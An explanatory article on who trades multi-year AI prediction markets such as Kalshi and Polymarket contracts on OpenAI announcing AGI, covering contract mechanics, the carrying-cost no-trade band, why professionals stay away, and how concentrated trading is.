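# Who trades multi-year AI prediction markets, and whether they bias the prices

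## What is a multi-year AI market, and how does its price come about?

A prediction market is an exchange where people trade contracts on future events. Each contract pays a fixed sum if the event happens and nothing if it does not, and its price moves as traders change their estimates of the odds. The contracts once mostly covered politics and economic data. The platforms now also list tens of thousands of contracts on share prices and company events, according to The Korea Times' *Prediction market bets set the tone for Anthropic's much-awaited IPO* (2026).

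A multi-year AI market is a contract on an AI outcome that can take more than a year to settle. One example is a contract on whether OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, will announce artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI system as capable as a person, before 2030. Commentators often quote the price of such a contract as a probability, so 45 cents on the dollar becomes a 45 percent chance. Whether that reading is correct depends on who trades, on what terms, and on exactly what the contract pays for.

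The Information ranks Kalshi and Polymarket as the two biggest venues, and both take real money. Kalshi is an exchange regulated by the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees American derivatives markets. Polymarket runs on a blockchain, where each trader appears as a wallet (an address), and one person may have several. Manifold is a market that uses play money, which nobody can cash out. Metaculus, which often appears in the same lists of AGI odds, combines probabilities submitted by its users. It is not a market, because nobody buys or sells anything.

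### Shares, collateral and one trade

Each contract has two kinds of share. A YES share pays 1 dollar if the event happens, and a NO share pays 1 dollar if it does not, so someone who holds one of each is sure to receive a dollar. Polymarket's *How Positions Work* explains that a program on the blockchain locks up exactly 1 dollar of collateral for every pair, so winners do not depend on losers to pay them. Anyone can pay in a dollar and receive one YES and one NO share (a split), or hand back one of each and recover the dollar (a merge). After settlement, the holder of the winning share exchanges it for the dollar. According to Polymarket's notes for traders, some contracts can instead settle by dividing the dollar between the two sides.

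Suppose someone doubts that OpenAI will announce AGI before 2030 and buys 100 NO shares at 55 cents. She pays 55 dollars at once. The other 45 dollars come from whoever buys the matching YES shares. Then she waits. If OpenAI makes the announcement in 2028, the contract settles and she has lost her 55 dollars. If the end of 2029 passes without one, she collects 100 dollars, which is 45 more than she paid. Per share, she gains 45 cents or loses 55. Writing p for the probability of an announcement, her average result per share, in cents, is

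(1 − p) × 45 − p × 55 = 45 − 100p.

At a YES price of 45 cents, a NO buyer expects to profit if they put the probability of YES below 45 percent. A NO buyer who puts it at 30 percent expects to make 15 cents a share. A YES buyer expects to profit only if they put it above 45 percent. Neither side has an advantage if the probability is exactly 45 percent, which is why people read prices as probabilities.

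The sum leaves out time and fees. A YES holder who is right may collect years before the deadline, but a NO holder who is right has to wait until it passes, because the announcement could still come. While she waits, she gives up the return her money could earn elsewhere. Professional traders watch this carrying cost closely. Either holder can sell before settlement if she finds a buyer, who then takes over the rest of the wait. In Polymarket's example, a trader buys YES at 40 cents and sells at 70, gaining 30 cents.

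### How orders make a price

Traders, not the exchanges, set the odds on Kalshi and Polymarket. They post the prices at which they would buy or sell, and the order book lists the orders that haven't yet been matched. In an example from Kalshi's *The Orderbook*, the highest bid for YES is 71 cents and the lowest offer is 74. The same orders appear on the NO side as a bid of 26 cents and an offer of 29, because bidding 71 cents for YES is the same commitment as offering NO at 29.

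The trader whose order waits in the book is the maker, and the trader who accepts it is the taker. One order can make the same person both. Kalshi describes a purchase of YES contracts in which 250 fill immediately and 750 stay in the book until someone takes them or the buyer cancels. The taker trades at once but at a worse price. In Kalshi's *Makers and Takers*, NO costs 62 cents and YES costs 43, so a taker who bought both would pay $1.05 for a pair that is certain to pay out $1. A maker who bids for both sides pays less than $1 for the pair if both bids are filled.

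Because of this gap, a trader might not have been able to buy NO at 55 cents right away. Some time before mid-March 2026, Octagon AI, a vendor of market analysis, listed Kalshi's before-2030 contract on OpenAI at 48 cents for YES and 57 for NO. At those prices, buying NO immediately would have cost 57 cents. To get it at 55, the trader would have had to post a bid and hope that someone would pay 45 cents for YES.

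The gap between the bid and the asking price also leaves some doubt about which number to treat as the probability. Octagon AI gave 48 percent for the OpenAI contract, which is the asking price of YES. Polymarket appears to display the midpoint between the bid and the asking price. Its market *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?* concerns the stock-market debut of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. One range of values there was displayed at 65.5 percent while YES cost 68.3 cents and NO cost 37.3 cents. An offer to sell NO at 37.3 cents is equivalent to a bid for YES at 62.7 cents, and 65.5 is halfway between 62.7 and 68.3. By the same method, the OpenAI contract would have been displayed at 45.5 percent instead of 48, though it's possible that no one traded at either price.

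The price of a multi-year AI market comes from the best few orders in its order book, and people who think the price is absurd have no effect on it until they trade. In a rarely traded contract, those orders may belong to very few traders. In June 2026, Struct, a site that republishes Polymarket trades, showed a log for the contract on whether OpenAI will announce AGI by the end of that year. The latest 25 entries covered six days, and every trade involved one of two wallets, one selling YES at 13 cents and the other selling NO at 88 cents. Selling NO at 88 cents amounts to buying YES at 12 cents, so the two wallets made a market with a 1-cent gap between the buying and selling prices. The trades ranged from 16 cents to $104.

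### Volume and open interest

Volume is the total traded over a contract's life, and it counts a share again each time it changes hands. Open interest is the number of unsettled contracts that people still hold. Interactive Brokers (2023) gives an example from stock options, where the arithmetic is the same. If person A buys ten contracts from person B and then sells ten to person C, volume is 20 and open interest is 10.

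Two newcomers to a prediction market can also create a pair of shares, one buying YES and the other NO, and two holders can dissolve a pair by selling one of each. The log at Struct seems to show two holders doing this, with one wallet selling 118.04 YES shares and another selling 118.04 NO shares in the same trade. Presumably the exchange merged the pairs and paid the collateral to the two sellers, so the trade increased volume but reduced open interest.

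Open interest shows how much money is at stake. According to Allium, a data provider, each Kalshi contract pays 1 dollar, so 10,000 open contracts mean 10,000 dollars at stake. Volume can't be read this way, because a few people trading the same shares back and forth can produce a large figure with little money committed at the end. A contract that people buy and then hold for three years may have low volume and comparatively high open interest. Volume does give a rough idea of attention. According to The Korea Times, a contract on the timing of Anthropic's stock-market listing had drawn 6 million dollars by late October 2026. The figure for Polymarket's contract on an OpenAI announcement was about 78,000 dollars in June.

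### What the contracts pay for

The main AGI contracts on the two real-money venues settle on whether a company says it has achieved AGI, regardless of whether the claim is true.

According to the copy at Struct, Polymarket's version pays YES holders if "OpenAI or an official representative of the company announces" by 31 December 2026 that it "has created an artificial general intelligence (AGI)". Official information from OpenAI is the primary evidence, but a consensus of credible reporting can also count. That deadline makes the contract short for a multi-year market.

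Kalshi has a series of contracts on whether OpenAI will announce that it has achieved AGI, with separate contracts for before 2027, before 2028 and before 2030. The rule for the longest begins, "If OpenAI announces that they have attained AGI by Dec 31, 2029", and OpenAI is the only source used to verify the outcome. The wording comes from *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?*, a page from Solflare, a cryptocurrency wallet that offers Kalshi's contracts to its users. The page's title is misleading because the rule requires only an announcement. The CFTC's *Designated Contract Market Products* (2024) lists a Kalshi contract with a more accurate title, "Will OpenAI claim to have achieved AGI by date?", certified on 5 January 2024. Certification does not mean that the regulator endorsed the question. According to InGame, an exchange notifies the CFTC of a new contract and may list it if the CFTC does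 not object in time.

Kalshi's series on whether any company will achieve AGI, with deadlines at the start of 2029, 2030 and 2031, has much longer rules, which Solflare's *When will any company achieve AGI?* reproduces. They require a public or private company to have officially announced "that it has achieved Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)". The words "attained", "reached" and "developed" also qualify, but phrases such as "AGI-like", "AGI-level", "near-AGI" and "toward AGI" do not. A private company counts only if its identity is verifiable and at least two of the listed business news outlets cover its finances or profile, which presumably rules out a shell company founded to make the announcement. The rules also ban trading by employees of the sources that verify the outcome and by anyone with material non-public information, which should exclude the people who would know first about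 an announcement.

None of these rules defines AGI, so a trader's position may not show when they expect it to arrive. Someone who thinks AGI is decades away can sensibly buy YES on the any-company contract because they expect some company to exaggerate in a press release, while a trader who expects AGI in two years can buy NO on OpenAI if they think its lawyers will avoid the word. Traders do reason this way. In the comments on a Manifold question, *Will OpenAI claim that it has achieved AGI in 2025?*, one user argued that OpenAI reportedly needed 100 billion dollars in profits before it could declare AGI. Another answered that a claim was enough for YES, whether or not most people would accept the system as AGI.

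Not every claim about AGI settles these contracts. The headline of Benzinga's *Jensen Huang Saya AGI Has Arrived* (2026) gave a claim by the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia alongside the odds on an OpenAI contract that was still trading. Huang does not speak for OpenAI. A general remark that AGI has arrived would also seem to fall short of Kalshi's any-company rule, which requires a company to say that it has itself achieved AGI.

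Capability questions settle on measured performance. Under one set of Kalshi terms, YES pays if a specified model "has an ELO ranking of at least" a chosen number by a chosen date. An Elo rating turns the results of head-to-head contests into a score, as in chess. For its contract on the top AI model, Kalshi uses the Chatbot Arena leaderboard, where people compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. A filing by Kalshi (2024) covers the gap in Elo points between the best language models of OpenAI and Google. Anyone can check these numbers, which avoids disputes over what counts as AGI. But the questions are narrower, and the leaderboard may change over several years. Manifold's users also bet on when AGI itself will arrive. The Information found them evenly split on whether it would come before or after 2036, a question that Kalshi's announcement contracts don't cover.

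Kalshi's *AIPAUSE* is an example of a contract on AI risk. It covers a response to danger rather than harm itself; if a contract covered human extinction, no holder of YES could collect. YES pays if xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic or DeepMind "have paused development or training on any model", or any other AI research, "for safety reasons" before the date the exchange specifies. The evidence is the companies' own releases and reporting by *The New York Times*. A pause on a single model is enough, but a pause for commercial reasons doesn't count, so the outcome can depend on the reason a company gives. Prices move in steps of 1 cent, so the lowest possible bid for YES implies a probability of 1 percent.

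### The people who trade

Traders differ more in their motives than in their positions. A professional trader, whether a firm or a person, trades for a living and compares each position with other uses of the same capital. A hobbyist trades small sums for interest, practice or standing among other users. Committed believers and committed sceptics have settled public views on whether AGI or AI catastrophe is near. An expressive bettor buys a side to declare support or belief, and accepts a worse price to do so.

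One person can be several of these types of trader. An engineer who has argued for years that AGI is close and puts 50 dollars on YES because he enjoys following the price is both a believer and a hobbyist. If he pays 48 cents when a limit order at 45 might have filled, he may also be an expressive bettor, or he may just be in a hurry.

Trading records show what people traded but not why. In the June 2026 log at Struct, one wallet paid $2.08 for 15.38 YES shares and sold them three days later for $1.77. Those trades could have been made by a hobbyist trying out the site, a believer who lost confidence, or a programmer testing an automated trader. The owner of the wallet that kept selling NO at 88 cents may be a sceptic who bought lower and took a profit, a believer who split dollars into pairs of YES and NO shares to keep the YES shares, or a market maker reducing its inventory. Manifold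 provides a little more evidence of motive because its users often explain their trades in public, though they trade with play money.

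## Why do professional traders stay away, and where do they trade instead?

A professional trader can correctly judge that a multi-year AI market is mispriced and still have no reason to trade it, because the expected gain may not cover the carrying cost. The no-trade band is the range of prices at which neither buying YES nor buying NO has an expected gain large enough to cover that cost.

### The no-trade band

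Suppose an event has a true probability q and the contract settles in T years. The trader requires a yearly return r, which is what her money could earn in other investments. A dollar invested elsewhere would grow to (1 + r)^T dollars by settlement, so a dollar that arrives at settlement is worth only 1/(1 + r)^T dollars today. A YES share delivers that dollar with probability q. If she judges trades by their average result, she will buy YES only below

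q / (1 + r)^T.

A NO share pays out with probability 1 − q, so it is worth at most (1 − q)/(1 + r)^T to her. NO costs 1 dollar minus the price of YES, which means that she will buy it only when YES trades above

1 − (1 − q) / (1 + r)^T.

Between these two limits she does better to keep out. The terms with q cancel when one limit is subtracted from the other, and the width of the band is

1 − (1 + r)^−T.

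The width depends on the wait and the required return, however likely or unlikely the event is.

If an event has a 5 percent probability and settles in three years, a trader who requires a return of 4 percent a year would pay at most 4.4 cents for a YES share and 84.5 cents for a NO share. Neither is worth buying when the YES price is between 4.4 and 15.5 cents. A YES price of 12 cents would overstate the event's probability by a factor of more than two, but a trader who bought NO at 88 cents would get back 95 cents on average after three years. That is a return of about 2.6 percent a year, below the required 4 percent.

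Most of this band lies above the true probability. For an event with even odds, the band would be symmetrical, from 44.4 to 55.6 cents. When an event is unlikely, profit-seekers will trade soon after the price drops below the true probability, but they will tolerate a price well above it. The table shows how fast that tolerance grows for an event with a probability of 5 percent. The 10 percent column represents a fund with better uses for its capital.

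| Years to settlement | Band at a required return of 4% | Band at a required return of 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.8 to 8.7 cents | 4.5 to 13.6 cents |
| 3 | 4.4 to 15.5 cents | 3.8 to 28.6 cents |
| 5 | 4.1 to 21.9 cents | 3.1 to 41.0 cents |

Interest paid on collateral narrows the band, because r then covers only the return that the trader gives up beyond that interest.

The same arithmetic limits what an outsider can learn from a price. If YES trades at 45 cents with three and a half years to go, and traders who require 4 percent a year find neither side worth buying, the probability could be anywhere from about 37 to 52 percent. Within that range, people with other motives set the price.

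Two features of real contracts weaken this result. An announcement contract can pay YES holders early, which moves the lower limit closer to q but doesn't change the upper limit. Traders can also sell before the contract resolves. Someone who expects YES to fall from 12 cents to 6 within a few months can buy NO, sell it after the fall and largely avoid the carrying cost. But her profit depends on other traders changing their minds soon, and on finding a buyer in a contract that may trade only a few times a day.

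Some professional trades make an immediate profit. If the bids for YES and NO add up to more than 1 dollar, anyone can exchange a dollar for one YES share and one NO share and sell both right away. This keeps the YES and NO prices consistent with each other, but it doesn't bring the market price closer to the true probability.

### How much there is to win

Outside the band, a trader can expect only a small profit. Kalshi's contract on an OpenAI announcement before 2030 had an open interest of about 64,300 contracts in June 2026. Even a trader who held one side of all of them, with an edge of 10 cents on each, would expect to earn only 6,430 dollars over three and a half years.

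Much of that sum only replaces what the money would have earned elsewhere. Suppose YES costs 45 cents and the true probability is 35 percent. The trader pays 55 cents for each NO share, about 35,400 dollars in total, and expects a return of 4.9 percent a year. The same money invested at 4 percent a year would have earned about 5,200 dollars. She therefore expects to gain only about 1,200 dollars more from the OpenAI trade, before fees and any payment for her time.

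Open interest doesn't limit how much a trader can buy, since new buyers can create more pairs. But someone has to take the other side, and each purchase uses up the best offers in the book. In Works in Progress' *Why prediction markets aren't popular* (2024), Whitaker and Mazlish give the example of a contract that trades at 50 cents and a trader who thinks it is worth 60. Buying more than 100 dollars' worth pushes the price to 60, so her research earns her only a few dollars, and she has to file an extra tax form. They add that an edge of 1 percent in a billion-dollar market is worth more than an edge of 10 percent in a 50-million-dollar market.

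### Savers, gamblers and sharps

Whitaker and Mazlish explain why such markets are small by asking who would want to trade in them. They divide traders in any market into savers, gamblers and sharps.

Savers buy shares and bonds because these grow on average. A prediction market only moves money from losers to winners, minus fees, so savers such as pension funds have no reason to hold its contracts. Gamblers accept an expected loss for the excitement, but they want a result soon. Sharps, who include most professional traders, try to profit from better analysis. They do best against savers and gamblers, who trade for reasons other than beating the market.

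Without those other groups, sharps can trade only with one another, which Whitaker and Mazlish compare to joining a poker table full of champions. Anyone who offers a trade may know something the other trader doesn't, so the sensible response is to refuse. In the extreme case where all traders are rational and know this about each other, economists can prove that no trade takes place. This suspicion could keep professionals out of even a contract that settled tomorrow and tied up no money.

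Whitaker and Mazlish's evidence about gamblers comes mostly from sport. In late March 2024, bettors had staked £5,190 on the winner of that summer's Wimbledon and £227,421 on a minor tennis match under way in Naples. Similarly, 42 percent of the volume on the 2020 American presidential election came in the last week before the vote. Gamblers would have to wait far longer for an AI contract that settles in 2030 than for a bet on Wimbledon three months ahead, so they should find it even less attractive. But AI has an audience that follows the news closely and argues about it, which Whitaker and Mazlish think most subjects lack. They mention the race in 2023 to replicate a supposed room-temperature superconductor, which drew hundreds of thousands of dollars to a Kalshi contract.

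Their larger forecast, that prediction markets would stay small without subsidies, has failed. In *prediction markets need prestige*, Hanania attributes much of the markets' growth to an administration that largely left the sites alone. He adds that their essay was wrong in a way that supported some of its larger points, which is consistent with the trading data. Gamblers arrived in large numbers once the platforms offered sports. According to an analysis in the magazine Asterisk (2026), sports make up roughly 90 percent of Kalshi's volume. Sports, cryptocurrency prices and elections together account for more than 80 percent of Polymarket's.

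Traders in AI contracts show the same preference for quick results. Asterisk counts dozens of AI markets and reports $25 million of volume on which laboratory will have the best model on a given date, compared with about $78,000 in Polymarket's contract on an OpenAI announcement. Kalshi also runs a weekly version of the best-model question. Larger questions, such as whether current methods will lead to AGI, take years to answer or are hard to settle at all. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*, a column on forecasting, asks why the platforms would bother to solve these problems when sport is so profitable.

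Thin trading may also make the prices less accurate. Asterisk found that higher volume went with greater accuracy in markets that lasted 90 days or more, but found no statistically significant relationship in shorter markets. This is only a correlation, and 90 days is much shorter than three years, but it suggests that missing traders matter more in longer markets.

### Where the professional money goes

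Professional traders have no general objection to event contracts. Institutional trading on Kalshi rose from $622.7 million in April 2026 to $26.3 billion in October, according to figures the company provided for the Fortune article *Institutional trading on Kalshi jumped 4,124% in six months* (Chernikova, 2026). The number of institutional accounts that had traded rose from 312 to 822, and 242 of them traded more than $1 million a month. The figures exclude market makers and Kalshi's internal accounts.

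Dartmouth economist Eric Zitzewitz told Chernikova that the institutions fall into three groups. Some are market makers, who offer to both buy and sell and mostly try to balance their books. Others take the opposite side of parlays, bets that combine several outcomes and pay only if all of them happen. The rest trade single events against the habits of small traders, for example by selling overpriced unlikely outcomes.

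Professional traders would be the natural ones to correct an inflated AI price, but they can earn the same return much sooner elsewhere. If an outcome with a true probability of 5 percent trades at 12 cents and settles next week, buying NO earns about 8 percent on average. If the contract has three years to run, the same purchase takes three years to earn that 8 percent.

Kalshi's head of institutional business, Andy Ross, described a different clientele in a Reuters report published by Khaleej Times, *Prediction markets look to institutional investors for next phase of growth* (2026). He said large clients tend to buy contracts on scheduled, usually monthly events, such as payroll data, and want to hedge "the next few months". These clients probably account for little of the October total. Chernikova cites Ticker Tracker figures showing that financial and economic contracts made up less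 than 1 percent of Kalshi's volume in the 30 days before 20 November, against about 85 percent for sports and combination bets (parlays). Those shares cover all traders, not only institutions, but Karl Whelan, an economist at University College Dublin, also suspects that parlays explain most of the institutional growth, according to UA.News' *Institutional trading volumes on prediction market platform Kalshi rose 4,124%*. Football and payroll contracts both settle within weeks or months.

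Hedgers could in principle accept a long wait and a poor price, because they are buying protection. Greenlight Commodities, a broker in Houston, has arranged hedges on Kalshi for clients including an environmental fund with an interest in California's carbon auction. Chernikova reports that Greenlight's trades are typically $100,000 to $250,000. Even $100,000 is more than the total payout on all open contracts in Kalshi's before-2030 OpenAI market.

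It is also unclear who would need that hedge. Ross argues that an event contract lets a fund trade a political outcome directly, without shorting shares that may move for unrelated reasons. But a company that fears competition from AGI would lose business to a powerful system whether or not OpenAI called it AGI, so a contract on OpenAI's announcement would protect it poorly. Whitaker and Mazlish think that firms mostly want protection against price movements, such as a fall in the stock market, and that existing derivatives already provide it.

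Many funds do not trade on these platforms. Franklin Templeton, an asset manager, told Chernikova that it uses the prices as data but takes no positions on specific events. An extract at Briefly's *How hedge funds are tapping prediction markets and their data* says funds stay out because the markets are too shallow for large bets and compliance departments would probably object. UA.News adds that Kalshi's full-collateral requirement may hold back further institutional growth. The requirement is most burdensome for long contracts because they tie up money the longest.

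In *Beyond Profit Rankings*, Jia and Sun (2027) ranked about 1.54 million Polymarket wallets by estimated trading profit in 2026 up to 17 October. More than two-thirds had lost money, while the top 1 percent had made 89.2 percent of all gains. Sports and cryptocurrency made up substantial shares of what these wallets bought each day, with noticeable amounts in esports and politics at times. AI is not among the sectors Jia and Sun discuss.

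The ranking is imperfect evidence about professionals. Jia and Sun chose the wallets in hindsight, so some owners may have just been lucky, and the ranking counts repeated purchases rather than net investment. It also favours markets that settle quickly, because someone who buys a contract on 2030 cannot have collected on it yet. A separate screen for "smart money" favours them even more. It requires at least 20 settled events in 180 days, so a specialist in multi-year AI markets could never pass it, however good her judgement.

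With that caveat, the candidate wallets seem to prefer a short wait. Of the 418 whose timing Jia and Sun could evaluate, 182 entered mainly late in a contract's life. But in one of their examples, a wallet spent $442.79 in September 2026 on YES shares in J.D. Vance winning the 2028 Republican nomination, almost two years before settlement, adding to a position of nearly 5,000 shares. The same wallet had made 64 purchases and 65 sales in political markets, so its owner may well have planned to sell early. A distant deadline evidently does not deter every active trader, at least where buyers are easy to find, but buyers are scarcer in AI contracts.

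### Trading AI through interest rates

A fund with a firm view on AI can trade on it in much larger markets. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) argues that long-term interest rates, after inflation, should rise when investors expect transformative AI. The paper considers two extreme outcomes, one in which AI serves human purposes and the world economy grows by more than 30 percent a year, and one in which AI causes human extinction. People have less reason to save if they expect to be much richer, and no reason if they expect to be dead, so borrowers have to pay higher rates in either case.

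Economists usually express this reasoning through the Ramsey rule. In a simple form that includes the risk of death, it is

real interest rate = impatience + yearly risk of death + γ × growth in consumption,

where γ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value to people as they get richer. If γ is 1, an increase of 5 percentage points in expected growth raises the real rate by 5 points. An extinction risk of 1 percent a year adds about 1 point.

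In their original post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish observed that real rates over 30 to 50 years were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely to arrive within that time or investors were badly underestimating how soon it would come. A trader who believes the second can bet on higher real rates, for instance by shorting long-dated inflation-linked bonds. She profits as soon as other investors agree with her, perhaps years before any AGI exists, and she can profit even if what spreads among them is a fear of extinction.

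However, interest rates may move the wrong way. Andrews and Farboodi (2025) found that long-term American bond yields fell around releases of new AI models. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) replicated the result but found that yields rose by roughly a tenth of a percentage point around the median release of an open-weight model, one that anyone can download. The total effect across open and closed models was hard to distinguish from zero. *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (Marginal Revolution, 2026) adds a theoretical objection, presenting a model by Caleb Maresca of New York University in which growth rises from 2 to 11 percent but the risk-free interest rate falls to nearly zero.

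These results make the bond market less useful both for gauging AI expectations and for trading on them. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) still cite the original claim in a discussion of AI and long-run interest rates. But in an interview recorded in March 2026, the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin was still discussing why Silicon Valley's hopes for growth had not shown up in rates. Share prices are no easier to interpret. Chow and colleagues note that faster growth would raise future profits, but higher interest rates would reduce what those profits are worth today, and a fear of extinction would lower share prices. With an announcement contract, it is at least clear which side gains if OpenAI makes the announcement. The bond market is large and easy to exit, but its connection to AGI is much looser.

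### Do professionals really stay away?

Nobody has shown directly that professionals avoid multi-year AI markets; the claim is an inference from these incentives. According to UA.News, public data do not show which Kalshi contracts institutions trade. One hundred-thousandth of October's institutional volume is $263,000, about four times the June open interest in the before-2030 OpenAI contract, so institutions could have traded that contract heavily without visibly changing the overall figures. Polymarket's records show every wallet's trades but not whether its owner is a firm or a hobbyist.

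Market makers are the professionals most likely to trade in these markets. *The House Always Wins, Even on House-less Kalshi* (Davis-Diver, 2026) reports that Kalshi "aggressively pursues" quantitative trading firms and hedge funds as market makers. One such firm, Susquehanna, had joined by April 2024. The Roosevelt Institute's *Since Kalshi's Launch, Ordinary Users Have Lost Half a Billion Dollars* (2026) claims that most participants end up competing against professional traders. This is weak evidence about AI contracts, because the institute is an advocacy group and sport dominates the platform. Still, a firm that Kalshi pays to keep prices posted across many markets might quote prices for an AGI contract as one of hundreds.

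Such a firm can make money inside the no-trade band without any opinion on AGI. The prices that Octagon AI listed for the before-2030 contract amount to a bid of 43 cents for YES and an offer of 48. A maker who buys a YES share at 43 and sells it at 48 earns 5 cents and gets her money back. If most customers want YES, she sells more than she buys and ends up holding the equivalent of NO shares. She then raises both quotes until enough people sell to her. Although a professional posts the price, it follows the balance of other people's orders.

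If no sellers appear, she holds her NO position until the end of 2029 and bears the carrying cost like anyone else. In a rarely traded contract, that risk gives her good reason to keep her orders small and the gap between her quotes wide.

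## How many people trade these contracts, and how concentrated is the trading?

Polymarket's contract on whether OpenAI will announce before 2027 that it has achieved AGI opened on 28 October 2025, according to a mirror of its page, *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI before 2027?* Struct counted 504 wallets that had traded it by 11 June 2026. Struct also has figures for two earlier versions, which expired in 2025 without an announcement. A page on the tracking site Orrery, *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI before 2027?* (2026), gives an earlier reading for the 2026 contract. Solflare's *Big Tech & Business* lists the volume of Kalshi's OpenAI series and of Kalshi's contract on a safety pause. A dash in the table means the trackers give no figure or the contract has settled.

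| Contract | Figures as of | Volume | Trades | Traders | Open interest | Quoted depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polymarket: OpenAI announces AGI by June 2025 | Settlement | $273,000 | 2,137 | 422 | – | – |
| Polymarket: the same by December 2025 | Settlement | $358,000 | 5,290 | 1,000 | – | – |
| Polymarket: the same by December 2026 | 18 May 2026 | $68,800 | – | – | – | $9,100 |
| Polymarket: the same by December 2026 | 11 June 2026 | $78,000 | 3,371 | 504 | – | $9,139 |
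| Kalshi: OpenAI announces AGI, all deadlines | June 2026 | $809,530 | – | – | 64,300 (before 2030 only) | – |
| Kalshi: AI company pauses research before 2027 | 8 June 2026 | $50,660 | – | – | – | – |

Kalshi's any-company contracts are smaller still. Third-party listings showed an open interest of only 1,000 to 2,000 in each.

The trackers agree on the 2026 contract. ClearMarket's *Will OpenAI announce it has achieved AGI before 2027?* (2026) listed $78,330 for it on 3 June. But these sites all repeat Polymarket's public records, so their agreement shows only that they copied the numbers correctly. The figure of 1,000 traders for the 2025 contract is suspiciously round and may be the most the site displays. If it is exact, at most 1,926 wallets traded the three Polymarket contracts, and fewer if some traded more than one. Nobody outside Kalshi can count its traders this way, because Kalshi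 has no public record of accounts.

Even the exact counts overstate how many people had a serious stake, because a wallet that spent a few cents counts the same as one that spent 5,000 dollars. In the last 25 entries of Struct's log for the December 2025 contract, 12 wallets bought YES at a tenth of a cent per share, spending about 60 cents in total.

Volume has a similar problem. Struct's log shows that near the end of the June 2025 contract, one wallet bought about 3,480 NO shares at 99.8 and 99.9 cents, tying up about $3,470 to earn about $5. Those purchases make up more than 1 percent of the contract's lifetime volume, but they reflect little more than the view that OpenAI would not announce AGI in the time left. Late trades like these may help explain why the average trade was about $128 in that contract and only $23 in the 2026 one, which still had six months left in June.

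Trading is light on most days. Volume in the 2026 contract averaged about $340 a day up to mid-May, but Orrery recorded only $10 in the 24 hours before its reading on 18 May. In the six days of trading that Struct logged in June, 329 shares changed hands. The wallets that traded with the two regular sellers paid or received about $97 in total.

### Contracts that settle sooner or make news

Weekly volume across all prediction markets reached $14.4 billion in June 2026, according to *Prediction markets just posted their third straight record-setting week*, a newsletter from the venture investor a16z crypto. At that rate, the markets together match the lifetime volume of Polymarket's AGI contract in about three seconds. The investor has an interest in reporting large numbers, and the football World Cup raised that week's total, but the AGI contract would still look small after any plausible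 correction.

AI contracts that resolve sooner attract much more trading. On 11 June, Struct showed $1.82 million of volume on whether Anthropic would have the best model at the end of the month. The contract on Alibaba, which traders gave almost no chance, had $634,000, eight times the volume of the AGI contract. A question about whether OpenAI would release GPT-5.6 by 15 June had $225,000. Lance!'s *Mercado de previsão sobre quem vai dominar a IA em 2026* (2026), an article in a Brazilian sports paper, reports that a Kalshi market on the best AI at the end of 2026 had more than $8.72 million of volume by 14 August.

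On 27 April, Struct's *Artificial Intelligence Markets* listed $2.29 million of volume by 6,250 traders under Polymarket's AI tag. The AGI contract had ten traders and about $2,600 of volume, roughly 0.1 percent of the total, apparently over the same recent period.

How long traders expect to wait seems to matter more than the formal deadline. Besides the $6 million on the timing of Anthropic's stock-market debut, The Korea Times reports about $3 million on the company's value at the close of trading. Polymarket's page for a market on the valuation showed $319,365 in early November 2026. That market's deadline is 31 December 2027, so it can take more than a year to settle and formally counts as a multi-year AI market. But the listing looked likely within weeks, and people traded the contract as if it would settle soon. An AGI contract with the same deadline has no such expected date.

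Contracts about people in the news can draw more money in two days than the AGI contract had drawn in seven months. Traders staked more than $220,280 across several deadlines on whether Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, or his wife would file for divorce, within about 48 hours of the market's opening (Cybernews, *You can now bet on exactly when Jensen Huang will get divorced*, 2026). A contract on when he would leave his post had drawn nearly $300,000 by 9 November (Grigera Naón, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang is likely to keep his job for now*, 2026). Two weeks later, the volume on three contracts about his return had passed $11 million (Grigera Naón, *Prediction markets put Jensen Huang's odds of returning at 11% on Sunday*, 2026).

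Polymarket applies the label "AI" to *Jensen Huang divorce by December 31, 2026?*, so the total volume under that label includes trading unrelated to AI forecasting.

Contracts on the rental price of AI chips, a subject closer to AGI, drew a middling amount of trading. Fortune (2026) reports $4.4 million of volume on Kalshi up to 27 July and $285,000 on Polymarket. Kalshi's figure is notional, meaning each contract counts as $1 whatever the buyer paid. If Solflare's figure of $809,530 for the OpenAI series is also notional, traders paid much less than that.

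About 517,000 of the chip contracts were still open on Kalshi, equal to 12 percent of their trading volume. In the OpenAI series, open interest in the before-2030 contract alone equaled 8 percent of the volume across all deadlines. The ratio for the whole series must be higher, since people also hold the shorter contracts, but perhaps not by much. These figures don't clearly show that buyers of AGI contracts hold them longer than other traders do.

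### Concentration across Polymarket

*Polymarket-v1 Database* (Qin and Yang, 2026) presents the fullest record of Polymarket's traders. The archive contains 1.2 billion trade records from about 1.3 million markets, from November 2022 until 28 April 2026, when Polymarket's first exchange system made its last settlement. For each trade, the blockchain records which address was the maker, which was the taker, and whether the taker bought or sold.

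The top 1 percent of maker addresses account for 84.1 percent of maker volume, while the top 1 percent of taker addresses account for 69.7 percent of taker volume. Posting orders is evidently more specialised than accepting them. Hosseinzadeh and colleagues find that 1 percent of wallets make 79.2 percent of trading. Qin and Yang count 1.24 million maker addresses and 2.61 million taker addresses, though many wallets presumably appear in both groups.

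PYMNTS's *Most Polymarket Users Lose Money as Top Accounts Win Big* (2026) summarises Bloomberg's analysis of about 2 million wallets active since the beginning of 2025. Five percent of wallets accounted for 75 percent of the volume and made $131 million, which the remaining wallets lost. Bloomberg counted 823 accounts that made more than $100,000 each. Almost half of all wallets gained or lost less than $10, which Bloomberg took as a sign that people were trying out the site.

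Bloomberg found that the top 5 percent of wallets account for 75 percent of the volume, which implies less concentration than Qin and Yang's figures. The two analyses cover different periods and may treat makers and takers differently. Both find that a small group does most of the trading, while a very large number of people barely trade.

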